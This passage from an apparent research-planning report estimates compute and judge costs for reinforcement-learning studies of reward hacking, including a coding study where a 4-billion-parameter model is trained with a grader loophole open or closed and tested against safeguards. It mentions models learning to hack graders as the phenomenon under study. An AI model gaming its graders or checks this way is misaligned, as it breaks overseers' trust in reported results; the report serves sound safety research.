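The cheapest useful study repeats Prime Intellect's secret-word experiment with a 1-billion-parameter model. Testing six words and a control without the bonus, with ten seeds each, takes 70 runs. Pilots and mistakes add another 30, for a total of 100. At the $0.64 per run that Prime Intellect reported in May 2026, the study costs $64. A program computes the whole reward, so the study needs no judge calls.

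The estimate depends most on whether the researcher pays for a whole processor. Each run took 30 minutes, but the company's figure of $0.64 covers only 13 minutes of an H100 at the late-November price of $2.95 an hour, so it probably reflects a shared or cheaper processor. Renting an H100 for all 50 hours would cost $148.

### A coding study with five arms and ten seeds

The second budget is for training a 4-billion-parameter model on LeetCode problems for 400 steps. The study has five arms: one with the loophole open, one with it closed, and three with safeguards, two of which use a judge model. With ten seeds per arm, that makes 50 runs.

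The low estimate adds 25 runs for pilots and failures, which is reasonable for someone reusing a published environment. The high estimate adds 100, which brings the total to three times the number of reported runs, much as in Wong's project. Two fifths of all runs need a judge, which reads 2,000 tokens for each of 102,400 rollouts. In the low estimate, the researcher hosts the judge on as many GPUs as the training run uses, and the judge keeps up with training. In the high estimate, the researcher pays for a hosted judge at $1.00 per million tokens.

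| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Runs, including pilots and failures | 75 | 150 |
| GPU-hours per run | 8 | 12 |
| Price per GPU-hour | $4.59 | $6.88 |
| GPU rental for training | $2,750 | $12,400 |
| Runs with a judge | 30 | 60 |
| Judge cost per run | $37 | $205 |
| Judge cost in total | $1,100 | $12,300 |
| **Total** | **$3,900** | **$24,700** |

The judge's price affects this budget most. Switching from the self-hosted judge to the hosted one raises the low estimate from $3,900 to $8,900, while doubling the number of runs instead raises it to $7,700. Researchers can avoid much of this cost if they can answer the research question with a probe, or with a judge that reads only a sample of rollouts after training.

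### An agent study with a 20- to 30-billion-parameter model

Few safety studies of this kind report how much compute they used, so the budget starts from the software-repair run described earlier, in which each step with an 8-billion-parameter model took 3.25 GPU-hours.

The study has three arms with five seeds each and uses free, open tasks. The low estimate assumes a mixture-of-experts model, which might take no longer per step. The high estimate assumes an ordinary 30-billion-parameter model, whose steps would take 2.6 times as long if time grows with model size as it did in Kim and colleagues' timings.

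| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Runs, including pilots and failures | 20 | 30 |
| Steps per run | 100 | 200 |
| GPU-hours per step | 3.25 | 8.6 |
| GPU rental at $4.59 or $6.88 | $29,800 | $355,000 |
| Sandboxes | $1,200 | $9,900 |
| **Total** | **$31,000** | **$365,000** |

Each of the 128 sandboxes has two virtual CPU cores and 4 gigabytes of memory. At Nebius's October rates of $0.015 per core-hour and $0.0045 per gigabyte-hour, the sandboxes add 3% to 4% to the rental cost.

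Of the assumptions in the budget, GPU-hours per step affects the total most and is the least certain. Measuring it in a five-step trial costs $75 to $300.

If a failure occurs in a third of runs, an experiment with five seeds has a 13% chance of missing it. Raising all three arms to ten seeds would add 15 runs, which would cost between $22,000 and $178,000. Someone with less money could compare safeguards on the 4-billion-parameter model first, then use the agent runs to check only the most promising one.

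### An order of spending that limits waste

The table applies to the coding study, with 12 GPU-hours per run at $6.88 per GPU-hour. It leaves out judge calls and any extra pilots.

| Stage | Cost | Reason to stop and fix something |
|---|---|---|
| Put a correct solution, an empty one and a known hack through both graders | under $1 | Any grade differs from the expected one |
| Sample about 3,300 answers from the starting model | $5 | The model already hacks often, or never tries |
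| Train one seed with the loophole open and one with it closed | $165 | The open run doesn't hack, or the closed run doesn't get better at the task |
| Bring all five arms to three seeds | $1,070 | A safeguard has already failed |
| Run the other seven seeds of each arm | $2,890 | |

The first three stages cost about $170, or 4% of the total for all five. They would catch a broken grader, a missing loophole or a task the model can't learn, any of which would otherwise spoil all 50 runs.

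A single run that shows no hacking with the loophole open is weak evidence that the recipe has failed. On Wong's easiest problem set, only 60% of unprotected runs ended in hacking, so the first run would show none 40% of the time. Two more seeds are worth running before changing the recipe.

Training settings should stay fixed once the comparison begins. Wong's group tuned theirs on the coding task, then kept them for all three environments and every safeguard. Retuning for each arm would add runs and could favour whichever arm was tuned the most.

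Judge calls can wait until the open run has finished. Grading 2,000 of the run's saved rollouts then costs about $4 and shows whether the judge recognises the hacks before anyone pays to use it in 20 runs.

### What a write-up should report

Wong's bill covers pilots and failures, which most papers leave out, but it gives dollars without GPU-hours or a number of runs. The 670 runs in the follow-up paper come with GPU-hours but no price. Someone planning a similar study needs all of these:

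- the type and number of GPUs, with GPU-hours for a typical run and for the whole project
- the number of runs, with pilots, crashes and abandoned settings counted separately from the published arms
- the steps, prompts per step, rollouts per prompt and average answer length, measured early and late in training
- the judge model, the number of calls, the tokens per call and the resulting bill
- the CPU cores, memory and storage used for grading and sandboxes
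- the price paid per GPU-hour, with the provider, the dates and whether the machines were interruptible

GPU-hours are more useful than dollar figures because a reader can multiply them by the current price. For a common reference price, S&P Global Energy has introduced daily US assessments for H100, H200, B200 and B300 processors, with separate figures for on-demand and interruptible machines, but they are available only to subscribers.

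List prices are a poor estimate of what renters actually pay. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October 2026 the median advertised price of an H100 was $3.53 per hour, while an index of actual transactions was $2.74. A study that used 1,000 H100-hours would have cost $3,530 at the advertised price and $2,740 at the transaction price.
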